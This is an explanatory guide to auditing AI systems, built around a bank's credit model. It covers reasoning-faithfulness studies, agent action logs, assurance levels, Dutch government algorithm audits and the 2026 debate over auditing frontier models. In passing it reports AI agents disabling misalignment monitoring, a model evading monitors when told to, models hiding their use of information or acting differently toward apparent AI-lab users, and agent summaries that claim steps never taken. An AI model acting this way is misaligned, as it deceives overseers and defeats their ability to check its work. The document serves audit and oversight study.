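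All these percentages depend on what counts as naming a factor. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 cases three ways. A keyword search put faithfulness at 74.4%. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the cases without a keyword match raised it to 82.6%. A single judge, which decided whether the hint was a reason for the answer, put it at 69.7%. The method also changed the ranking of the 12 models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under the panel method but seventh under the single judge.

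The professor's opinion caused the most disagreement, because models often mentioned it without presenting it as their reason. In the lender example, ten more accounts might mention the employee's opinion in passing. Faithfulness would then be 30% or 50%, depending on whether the auditor counts them, so the auditor should write down the rule before reading any accounts. Published figures for DeepSeek-R1 range from 39% in Anthropic's study to 94.8% with Young's panel method. The studies also used different hints and probably different model versions, so the higher figure is not evidence of improvement.

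*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions without planted hints. This helps answer a vendor who objects that such hints are artificial and don't appear in real applications. Models' explanations may also be least likely to mention information that comes from a file or a database, as it would at a bank.

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 downloadable models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. The study asked the models for their views on questions such as whether a county should resettle refugees, and gave them evidence of the user's own leanings. This evidence appeared either in the user's message or, with identical wording, in a tool's output, as if the model had looked it up. The study then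 measured how often, when an answer followed the user's leanings, the reasoning recorded a decision to do so.

Every model recorded the decision less often when the evidence came from a tool than when it came from a message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models were also less open when they had to infer the user's views from raw emails or browsing history than when they read a summary. Telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between message and tool by at most 7 points. This measure is stricter than Young's, since mentioning the user's views is not enough, so its percentages should not be compared with Young's. The gap is still solid evidence because each model was compared with itself.

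### Using an account to predict the model

An account can also be judged by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models short descriptions of people and asked for a yes-or-no prediction, for instance whether an employee would soon leave, along with an explanation. Other language models then had to predict the first model's answer about a similar person, once without its explanation and once with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

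Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 75% of the time without the explanation and 82.5% with it, the gain is 0.075/0.25, or 30%. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to about 37%. The researchers drew the same conclusion when they used reasoning text instead of explanations.

This is evidence that the explanations contain information, but much of the gain does not depend on any special access the model has to its own reasoning. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, most of the gain remained. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes.

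About 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. GPT-5.2, for example, had to choose between a car continuing into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. With the genders swapped, it chose to swerve.

An auditor who can query a model can run an altered case and see the answer instead of predicting it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated this in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). A language model looks for odd behaviour in another model's responses, proposes causes, edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses to each version. In 26 of 30 attempts at one prompt, Google's Gemma misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code could return. The investigating model proposed that the variable names "max" and "min", which suggest a range, were the cause. After it renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made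 the error in 1 of 30 attempts.

A complete investigation cost $1 to $2. Karvonen and colleagues also gave predictors three tools for reading a model's internals, but none improved predictions of what an edit would do. The auditor in the lender example, who has no access to the weights, therefore loses little when predicting the effects of edits.

### When the model needs to write to reach the answer

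Reasoning text is better evidence when the model cannot do the task without it. If a model has to write out intermediate results to reach an answer, those results are difficult to hide. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, a paper by Emmons and colleagues that Davies and Bearman cite, makes this claim.

*One Faithful Pass* cites some experimental support for this, from a study in which answers depended more on the written steps when problems needed more computation and when the model had been trained for reasoning. The answers of larger models without that training tended not to depend on the written steps. Davies and Bearman also report OpenAI's view that monitoring reasoning text would probably have caught its agents' unsanctioned activity in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, had the monitor been running. This is a developer's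 judgement about what would have happened, so it is weaker evidence than a test.

Suppose the bank also used a language model to work out an applicant's disposable income from two years of bank statements. If the model needed to write out the monthly totals, the auditor could recalculate them from the statements instead of relying on inquiry, and would find a wrong total if the model had omitted a rent payment. But the totals would not show whether the applicant's name had affected the final recommendation, because the model could reach that recommendation without writing anything more.

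An auditor can test whether a model needs its written reasoning to reach its answers. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes two research methods: removing steps to see whether the model still gets the answer, and inserting an error to see whether it carries through to the answer. An auditor who can only query the model can turn the written reasoning off, if the vendor offers that setting. If the bank's model matches the agreed labels 93% of the time with the reasoning and 92% without it, the model hardly needs the reasoning for this task, and the auditor should not rely on what the text contains.

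A test result for one version of a model may not hold for the next. The UK's AI Security Institute found that, without any written reasoning, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, could solve maths problems that would take a human expert about half an hour. According to the AI news site Transformer, this was ten times better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, researchers told models to answer a question while reasoning about something else, and only Astra managed it.

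OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its reasoning text than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to try. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and takes this to mean that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. Labelling a short statement is one such task, so the risk may apply there.

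Most of these findings come from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do but not how often it evades monitoring unprompted. Auditors cannot learn this from developers' reports either. Davies and Bearman reviewed disclosures up to mid-October 2026 and found that none of the three leading developers publishes a full set of faithfulness tests.

### Agents and their action logs

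An auditor has better evidence for checking an agent's account of its work. An agent works by calling tools, such as a search engine or a customer database, and the software that runs it can record every call, its time and its result. If the bank uses an agent to prepare loan files, and the agent ends each file with a summary of its work, the auditor can compare the summary with that record.

| The agent's summary | The action log | What the auditor can conclude |
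|---|---|---|
| It checked the applicant's payslips | It opened the payslip file at 10:02 | The agent had the figures, but may not have used them |
| It confirmed her job with her employer | No message or call to the employer | The summary is false, unless the log is incomplete |
| No mention of a web search | It searched for her name at 10:04 | The agent used a source it did not report |

An agent's log is stronger evidence of what it did than its own summary. Ordinary software records the log as the actions happen, while the agent writes its summary afterwards and may include usual steps that it didn't take. If the two conflict, the auditor should start from the log and look for a reason to doubt it.

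The auditor needs to test the action log, like the bank's log of decisions, before relying on it, and the agent must not be able to edit it or switch it off. This is a practical concern, since OpenAI has published a report on misaligned agent activity titled "Suppressing misalignment monitoring alerts and disabling misalignment monitoring". Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI printed plain-language interpretations beside the agents' reasoning in that report, presumably because readers would have struggled with the original.

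Outside records can show whether the log is complete. If the agent requests credit reports, the credit bureau will have its own list of requests. If the bureau confirms 412 requests for March and the bank's log contains only 409, the auditor has three requests to trace and a reason to check for other omissions.

A log records what each tool returned, including the kind of information that the models tested by Gema and colleagues were least likely to acknowledge using, but it does not show why the agent recommended a refusal. To test whether the web search affected the recommendation, the auditor can rebuild the file up to the final step and have the agent make its recommendation several times with the search results and several times without them. If it recommends refusal in 18 of 20 runs with the results and 4 of 20 without, the search affected the recommendation, and the bank has to explain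 why its agent was looking up applicants online.

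## Combining the results into an audit conclusion

The auditor in the lender example has replayed logged decisions, compared the credit model with a challenger, swapped applicants' postcodes and recalculated the vendor's explanations. The auditor now groups the results by claim and records what remains untested for each one. A count of passes and failures would have no clear meaning because each test checks something different.

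The auditor first needs to test the log claim again, because the replay contradicted the original version. Suppose the vendor now narrows the claim to exclude decisions from the first days of June and applications with a blank address, and the auditor replays a fresh sample of 299 decisions and finds no mismatch.

| Claim | Tests | Result | Still untested | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Replay of 299 decisions, then of 299 more for the narrower claim | Three mismatches, then none | Whether the log is complete and agrees with what the bank told applicants | False as first stated. The evidence supports the narrower claim, with a mismatch rate below 1% at 95% confidence |
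| Prediction | Comparison with a five-input challenger on 2,000 approved loans | Right about 91.5% of loans, against 90.0% | Refused applicants and other challengers | The evidence supports the claim only for applicants with known outcomes, and does not show a lead of the one point set in advance |
| Postcode | Paired test on 400 applications, with controls, and the vendor's attribution report | The swap reversed 9% of decisions, against a limit of 1%, but the report ranks postcode last | Applicants from poorer districts, and stand-ins such as home value | The paired test contradicts the claim |

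An overall mark of two out of three would hide the result that matters most to applicants, since an accurate log doesn't help someone who is refused a loan because of their postcode. All three conclusions also depend on the audit interface running the same version of the model that is used on applicants. If the vendor had connected the auditor to a different model, the audit would not support any of them.

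The 9% comes from the richer districts of one city, so the auditor has to check whether it is enough to settle a claim about all applicants. The lower end of its 95% interval is 6.6%. At that rate, postcode affects more than 1% of all decisions if those districts account for at least 16% of the log, even if it has no effect on other applicants.

Each test can also give a wrong answer by chance. If each of three claims has a 5% chance of being wrongly accepted, the chance of wrongly accepting at least one could be as high as 15%. To limit that chance to 5% for the whole report, the auditor can test each claim at about 98.3% confidence. This raises the clean sample needed to rule out a 1% mismatch rate from 299 to 408, so the auditor should choose the confidence level before testing starts.

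### Resolving the conflict over postcode

The auditor cannot average the results of the paired test and the vendor's report, because the first is a share of decisions and the second is in percentage points of predicted risk. The auditor also cannot give each result one vote, because the vendor could gain a majority by submitting two more charts from the same software.

A better method is to compare how likely each result would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. If changing the postcode reversed only 1% of decisions, 400 pairs would produce about four reversals, and 36 would almost never occur by chance. The vendor's chart could look the same whether the claim were true or false, because an input with a small average contribution can still reverse many decisions near the cutoff. The chart is therefore very weak evidence for the claim, although its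 figures are correct.

The auditor has traced the low ranking to a chart that split the effect of postcode between two bars, but six of the 36 reversals are unexplained. The audit report should mention these six, but the conclusion does not depend on them, because the other 30 alone make up 7.5% of the sample.

If the vendor disputes the facts, its staff can resubmit some of the 36 pairs while the auditor watches. The conflict may also mean that the vendor's other evidence is less reliable, so the auditor needs to re-examine any vendor figure they did not recalculate, such as the accuracy in the validation report.

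### Reasonable and limited assurance

Assurance is the confidence that an independent examiner's conclusion gives to people who rely on it. ISAE 3000, the IAASB's standard for assurance on subjects other than past accounts, defines two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, and states the conclusion positively: "In our opinion, the logged decisions match the approved version." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts more risk and reports only that nothing has come to light to suggest the claim is materially wrong.

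For limited assurance on the log claim, the auditor might read the version records, question the staff who release new versions and replay 59 decisions, which is enough to rule out a mismatch rate of 5%. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would replay at least 299 decisions and compare some log entries with letters the bank sent at the time. Even for limited assurance, if one of the 59 decisions failed to match, the auditor would have to investigate until it was clear whether the log had a material error.

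Neither level of assurance corresponds to a fixed percentage. The 95% confidence in the table accounts only for sampling error, and an auditor could reach it even when replaying a log that somebody had altered. Reasonable assurance also requires evidence that the log is genuine and that the auditor tested the right version of the model.

### What the audit report has to state

Diakopoulos says a strong audit is clear about its questions, its thresholds and the limits of its data and sampling. He adds that a company will find it harder to contest the findings if it cannot attack the methods. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement if major risks fall outside the audit's scope.

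| Item | Entry in the lender example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Three claims about the credit model. The audit does not cover the bank's language model, or whether the credit model is lawful or fair |
| Version | The version number in the bank's approval record, and how the auditor checked it |
| Dates | The period the log covers and the days on which the auditor sent queries |
| Access | The log, and queries that return scores. No code, weights or training data |
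| Thresholds | The 1% limit for postcode, with the date on which the auditor set it |
| Independence | Who paid, who drew the samples and what other work the auditor does for the bank or vendor |

Auditors should claim no more than the evidence supports, so "The model predicts default well" would be too broad. An auditor could write that, on 2,000 approved loans and at a 12% cutoff, this version of the model classified more borrowers correctly than a five-input logistic regression, and that the auditor reached no conclusion about refused applicants.

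An auditor should decline to reach a conclusion when missing evidence could have changed the answer. For example, the auditor should decline to judge the log claim if the vendor has deleted the approved version or insists on choosing the test cases. If the vendor allowed only 20 queries, even 20 matches would not rule out a mismatch rate of nearly 14%. When the missing evidence affects only one claim, the auditor can still report on the others. If nobody can show which model answered the queries, the auditor should decline to judge all three claims.

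Declining to give a conclusion is different from reaching a negative one. The auditor has enough evidence to say that the claim is false, though the vendor might prefer the auditor to call the postcode evidence inconclusive.

### When the evidence goes out of date

Evidence about a model's behaviour goes out of date faster than evidence about how a company manages it. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) rate the loss of assurance over time as high for audits of models, medium for audits of the systems around them and low for audits of company governance. They also cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit of one model could be out of date for most of the year.

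For the bank's credit model, the effect depends on what has changed:

| Change | What the auditor can keep | What needs new work |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor retrains the model | The conclusion about past decisions in the log | The prediction and postcode tests |
| The bank lowers the cutoff from 12% to 10% | All the scores already collected | A recount of errors and reversed decisions, with no new queries |
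| The vendor changes how its software looks up district prices | The conclusion about past decisions | The postcode test, and the prediction test if scores move |
| The local economy worsens and the model stays the same | The replay, and the scores from the paired test | The prediction test, once newer loans have outcomes |

The vendor may not announce every change, so the auditor can keep 20 applications with their scores and resubmit the applications every month. A score that moves by more than the tolerance shows that something has changed, but a change could also leave all 20 scores the same.

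A conclusion can also have an expiry date. Desai describes a new joint offering from the American accountants' institute, AICPA, and the certification company AIUC, in which testers re-examine AI agents every quarter. A fixed date is easy to enforce, but the report should also say that any retraining makes the conclusion expire early.

### When a language model drafts the report

An auditor with hundreds of test results may ask a language model to write them up. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (July 2026), Yoo tested whether such a model detects when its evidence is irrelevant. The model, Qwen 2.5 7B, reported on 60 passages from laws and policies on AI. It received each passage ten times, with the same instructions but a different package of evidence, and so wrote 600 reports.

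Some packages contained key sentences from the passage. Others contained internal evidence, meaning readings of the intermediate computations of a second small model, Gemma 2 2B, as it processed the passage. Many of the readings had readable labels such as "transparency". In one condition, Yoo supplied internal evidence from a different case without telling the report-writing model. Reviewers scored 240 of the reports from 1 to 5.

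| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Support from the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from the wrong case | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

All 60 reports with evidence from the wrong case got the worst possible score for misuse. They cited an average of 9.65 pieces of evidence, almost as many as the 10.13 in reports with the right internal evidence, so a long list of citations does not show that a report is good. Thirty-nine of the 60 still scored at least 4 for correctness, because the model could read the passage. Only three of those 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. A supervisor who checked only whether the conclusions sounded right would probably have approved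 most of these reports.

The misuse scores are more dependable than the correctness scores. On a subset of 20 cases, two reviewers agreed closely about misuse (a weighted kappa of 0.88) but much less about correctness (0.25). Both models were also small by 2026 standards, and a stronger model might notice the mismatch more often.

Yoo did not test a remedy for evidence from the wrong case. With evidence from the right case, misuse was lowest when the package held only sentences from the passage. Adding those sentences to internal evidence lowered the misuse score from 2.50 to 2.13. The cause is uncertain because the packages also differed in size. Misuse tended to be higher with larger packages, which suggests that giving the model less to cite might reduce it.

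Yoo's automatic check confirmed only that each cited item was in the package, so evidence from the wrong case could pass. The bank's auditor could label every result with its claim, model version and date, and have an ordinary program reject citations that do not match. The auditor could also occasionally add a result from another audit to see whether the draft relies on it.

### The Dutch audits of government algorithms

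The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines central government spending and policy, has gone further than most public auditors in combining many separate findings into one verdict on an algorithm. *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, by court staff Meijer-van Leijsen, Verhulst and colleagues, describes how its method was developed. The staff drew on existing standards, privacy law and discussions with experts, and tried the framework on three algorithms before publishing it in January 2021. The framework covers governance, model and data, privacy, and IT controls such as access rights and backups, as well as ethics, which is addressed within the other four parts.

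The Netherlands Court of Audit then applied the framework to nine algorithms. Its report *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) states that three met all the basic requirements and six did not.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver testing office | Helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive | Passed |
| Judicial collection agency | Matches traffic fines to names and addresses | Passed |
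| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Sends municipalities signals for checking welfare payments | Passed |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Rates the risk of applications for pandemic business support | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Benefits department of the tax administration | Assesses applications for housing benefit | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses applications for state pensions | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
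| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely, using the Crime Anticipation System (CAS) | Failed on several points, including no checks for bias |
| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Failed on several points, including poor outsourcing agreements |
| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photographs | Failed on several points, including poor outsourcing agreements |

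The Court's full Dutch report, *Algoritmes getoetst* ("Algorithms tested", Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), sets out the method. Each organisation had to explain, with documents, how it limited every risk in the framework. At least two auditors judged each control effective, partly effective or ineffective, using the documents, interviews and what they observed during the interviews. They sent their assessment to the organisation for comment and then judged the controls again. An ineffective control meant a high remaining risk, unless the context or another safeguard lowered it. One high risk on an important element was enough for an algorithm to fail, so good privacy practice could not make up for poor access control.

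This method tests how well an organisation controls its algorithm. The auditors could inspect the models, but the Algemene Rekenkamer does not list replays or paired tests among its methods. Six failures out of nine therefore do not mean that six algorithms gave wrong answers. For instance, the Court found that most of the organisations did not check for bias, and concluded that it could not rule bias out. The results also do not describe Dutch government as a whole, because the Court chose high-risk, high-impact algorithms.

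The passport photograph case resembles the lender example. The identity office had bought its algorithm from a supplier, and the contract did not clearly set out how the algorithm should work. The office did not know which variables the algorithm used and could not check whether it still worked properly. The Court treated this as a failure by the office, and a bank that cannot test its vendor's model could expect the same finding.

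The state secretary for digitisation asked technology and privacy officers whether the government could responsibly keep using the six algorithms, and accepted their assurance that it could for the time being. Several organisations disputed the findings, and the Court called the replies of the police and the migration directorate worrying. The Court also pointed out that switching off an algorithm has drawbacks. The benefits department needed more staff to check applications after it stopped using an earlier risk model in 2020.

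### Later Dutch audits

The Court has audited algorithms every year since 2022. The state secretary for the interior told parliament in 2025 that the Court was examining three algorithms in that year's audit, as in earlier years (Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). In *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*, van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen write that organisations have made great progress in documenting how they process data. They also found one with more than fifty privacy assessments to finish and only a small team to do them. Both are auditors at the Court, so their account of its influence is not independent.

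A wider survey, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), was less encouraging. It counted 433 AI systems at 70 organisations, which had not weighed the risks of more than half of them. Only 5% of the systems were in the public register. The police have since stopped using CAS, according to an NL Times headline (2024).

In May 2026 the Court reported on another police algorithm, iTrechter, which searches data from sources such as number-plate cameras for patterns that may point to crime. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* covers 48 risks, most of which the police controlled fully or partly. Each search profile can run for at most a year, which limits how long a bad one can do harm. But the police had not carried out the privacy assessment that the law requires. The highway team that the Court studied also kept no record of what its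 alerts led to, so nobody could work out how many were useful.

Answering Parliament's questions in *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the Algemene Rekenkamer said the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, which can occur when a neutral-looking pattern singles out one group. For about half the profiles it examined, the police had not explicitly justified the personal data they used. Asked whether the cameras complied with privacy law, the Algemene Rekenkamer answered that it had not examined this. A clear statement of scope lets an auditor give that answer without weakening the rest of the report.

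### The 2026 dispute over auditing frontier models

Auditors of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have no comparable framework. The need for one became urgent on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies to verify the slowdown. At Anthropic, the evaluators would have access similar to that of its own risk teams and could publish their findings. Amodei has an obvious interest in the proposal, since his company would be among those examined and would help set the terms.

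Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* collects objections from three specialists. One of them, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, called the proposal naive. He argues that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. He also wants an audit team to have an expert for every role in the development team. As an auditor, Chiodo may benefit from a larger role for auditors, but he also knows the practical problems first-hand.

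Chiodo and Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor who directs a consultancy, fear that evaluators who share an office with a company's staff will become reluctant to criticise them. They also distrust Anthropic's wish to redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information. Amodei's terms rule out redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but Edwards expects companies to make such choices for political and commercial reasons. Letting evaluators publish the number of redactions and the reason for each would be a partial safeguard, since readers could at least see how much was missing.

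Independence would not solve a problem raised by Jacob Steinhardt, which is that models may behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. Steinhardt leads Transluce, a nonprofit lab that studies AI models and so stands to benefit from demand for better tests. In August 2026, its researchers gave frontier models the same tasks but varied the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but when the user appeared to work at an AI lab, the models tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length. Newer models no longer reveal in their reasoning that they have recognised the user, as older ones sometimes did. Steinhardt told Krywko that the field does not really know how to solve this.

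Chiodo proposes sampling a model's behaviour in conditions that do not look like a test. Steinhardt objects that sampling ordinary conversations does not reveal new problems before they happen. Both points are sound, because a random sample of real use can show how often a known fault occurs, as the replay did for the bank's log, but will not reveal a dangerous ability that nobody has yet used.

A second proposal, an accord the White House released on 29 September, left open who may act as an auditor. In it, large AI companies agreed to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai objects that it does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Her company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would gain if the rules required accreditation,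 but the gap she describes is real. On her reading, a firm that helped design a company's safeguards could also assess them.

Gomez and colleagues suggest adding an internal audit team that reports to the company's board, with outside specialists doing some of the work. This team could see sensitive material with less risk of leaks, but it would depend on the company more than an outside firm does. Writing in December 2025, they found little evidence that assurance at frontier developers went beyond narrow technical claims.

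Evaluators can give assurance on a narrow claim, for example that a company ran the safety tests it reported on the version it released. Amodei's slowdown is harder to audit because "slower" has no agreed measure. Before anyone could test it, the companies and their evaluators would have to choose a measure of capability, a starting date and a maximum rate of improvement.
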